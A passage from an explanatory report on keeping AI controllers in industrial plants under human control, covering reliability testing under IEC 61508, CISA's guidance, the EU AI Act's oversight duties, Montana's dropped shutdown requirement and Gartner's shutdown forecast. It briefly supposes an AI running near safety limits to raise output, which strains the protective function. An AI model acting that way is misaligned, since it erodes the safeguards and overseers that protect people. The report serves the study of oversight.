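Engineers could in principle give an AI the safety function itself, but the standards make that difficult. The current IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. A company could instead try to show by testing that the AI is reliable enough, but this is slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI fails less than once in 100 demands, as SIL 2 requires, the company would need to test it in about 300 emergencies in a row without a failure. SIL 3 would take about 3,000. A simulator can produce that many overnight, but the results are valid evidence only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

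Sharma and Pursiainen describe two newer documents that address AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI in safety-related functions, and one of its approaches is to put non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. The first is a technical report, which sets no requirements, and the second is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. A company can't yet certify a learned controller against either document the way it certifies a shutdown valve.

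Surrounding the AI with a conventional safety function works only if the AI rarely needs it. If the function fails once in 200 demands and the AI pushes the pressure to the switching point four times a year, the protection fails about once in 50 years. An AI that runs close to the limit to increase production might need the function every week, and the same hardware would then fail about once in four years. An owner should therefore count how often the safety function steps in, and treat a rising count as a fault in the AI.

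### The guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published advice for companies that put AI into operational technology, the systems that run physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that humans remain responsible for safety, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its main requests on oversight and fail-safes are these:

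- Limit active control by AI unless a human is part of the decision.
- Set thresholds at which a process goes back to a non-AI system, and keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI.
- Write the AI's possible failures, and the way to bypass or replace it, into the existing safety and incident procedures.
- Negotiate contracts that leave the operator, not the supplier, in control of switching AI features off.
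- Train staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and keep up their manual skills.

Most of this advice matches what the accidents in earlier sections suggest. But the advice to keep a human in the decision is hard to apply to the well, because nobody can read, consider and approve a command in 8 seconds. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and suggest setting safety thresholds for calling a person in. They don't say how fast a fallback must work or how often to test it, so two companies could run very different plants and both claim to follow the advice.

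CISA also points out that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. The AI standards it recommends concern cyber security.

The document is advice. It says that it imposes no requirements and that anything a company does under it is voluntary.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, though the relevant part does not apply yet. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The Act allows fully automated operation, but systems must be designed so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, a system must have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it must respond to its human operator.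 The people overseeing it need competence, training and authority. A monitor that the AI can't alter fits the wording about constraints well. The requirement for authority is relevant to the ENEOS plant, where operators telephoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the National Law Review, the duties will now apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027.

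The amended definition of a safety component, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that only optimises a gas network's output has no safety function but might still qualify under the second part. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, so companies don't yet have a final answer on borderline cases.

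The list of sectors also omits oil wells and coal mines, though it would probably cover AI that guarded the town's water tank against overflow. Other EU laws may cover some of the machines used in wells and mines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) directs the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the machinery rules, and to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on such components.

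### Montana's missing shutdown requirement

Montana came close to legally requiring an off switch for AI that controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, would have required whoever deployed the AI to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Deployers would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to test and annually review a plan for running the facility without the AI. Few other proposals have covered both disabling the AI and operating without it afterward.

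The legislature removed the shutdown requirement, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms. At Zolnikov's own request, a Senate committee amended *Senate Bill No. 212*, replacing "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists it as requiring shutdowns, which may be why people sometimes cite it that way.

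Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the section now in force, requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The deployer must do this "after deploying the system", the reverse of normal safety practice. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The section also drops the duty to test a fallback.

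The definitions in the enacted text of Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) narrow its scope further. The law covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. It also excludes AI intended for "a narrow procedural task", so the owner of an AI that only adjusts a choke could argue that the law doesn't apply.

The main purpose of Montana's Right to Compute Act is to restrict the state's power to limit the private use of computers. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure among the public interests strong enough to justify such limits, but the enacted version replaced it with a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still try to pass a shutdown rule, but it would have to show that the rule was necessary and narrowly tailored.

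### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts that such a shutdown will happen by 2028. Gartner is a consultancy that sells advice on such risks, and the forecast is its opinion. The announcement gives no data, past case or probability, and refers clients to a fuller report. Its only example is a hypothetical model that mistakes ordinary demand on a power grid for instability and cuts off whole regions.

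The mechanism is plausible because conventional automation has already failed in a similar way. In June 2019 nearly all of Argentina, a G20 country, lost power. The government said the transmission company had altered the layout of a line without correctly adjusting the automatic system that disconnects generators after a fault. CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024 also shows how far one mistake in an update can spread. AI did not make the decision in either case.

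The same thing could happen through AI by 2028 only if a country gave an AI the authority to disconnect large parts of a network, with no independent check on its commands. Gartner says modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but it doesn't say which grids do so or what their AI can switch. Without that information, there is little basis for a date. The forecast would also be hard to score because it doesn't specify how much of a country's infrastructure has to stop, or for how long.

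Gartner recommends testing changes on a full digital copy of the system first, keeping a way to reverse them, and giving authorised operators a "kill-switch" or override. The first two measures are sensible even if the forecast is wrong. On a power grid, the switch should disconnect only the AI and leave conventional controls running. Operators would have to rehearse that handover.
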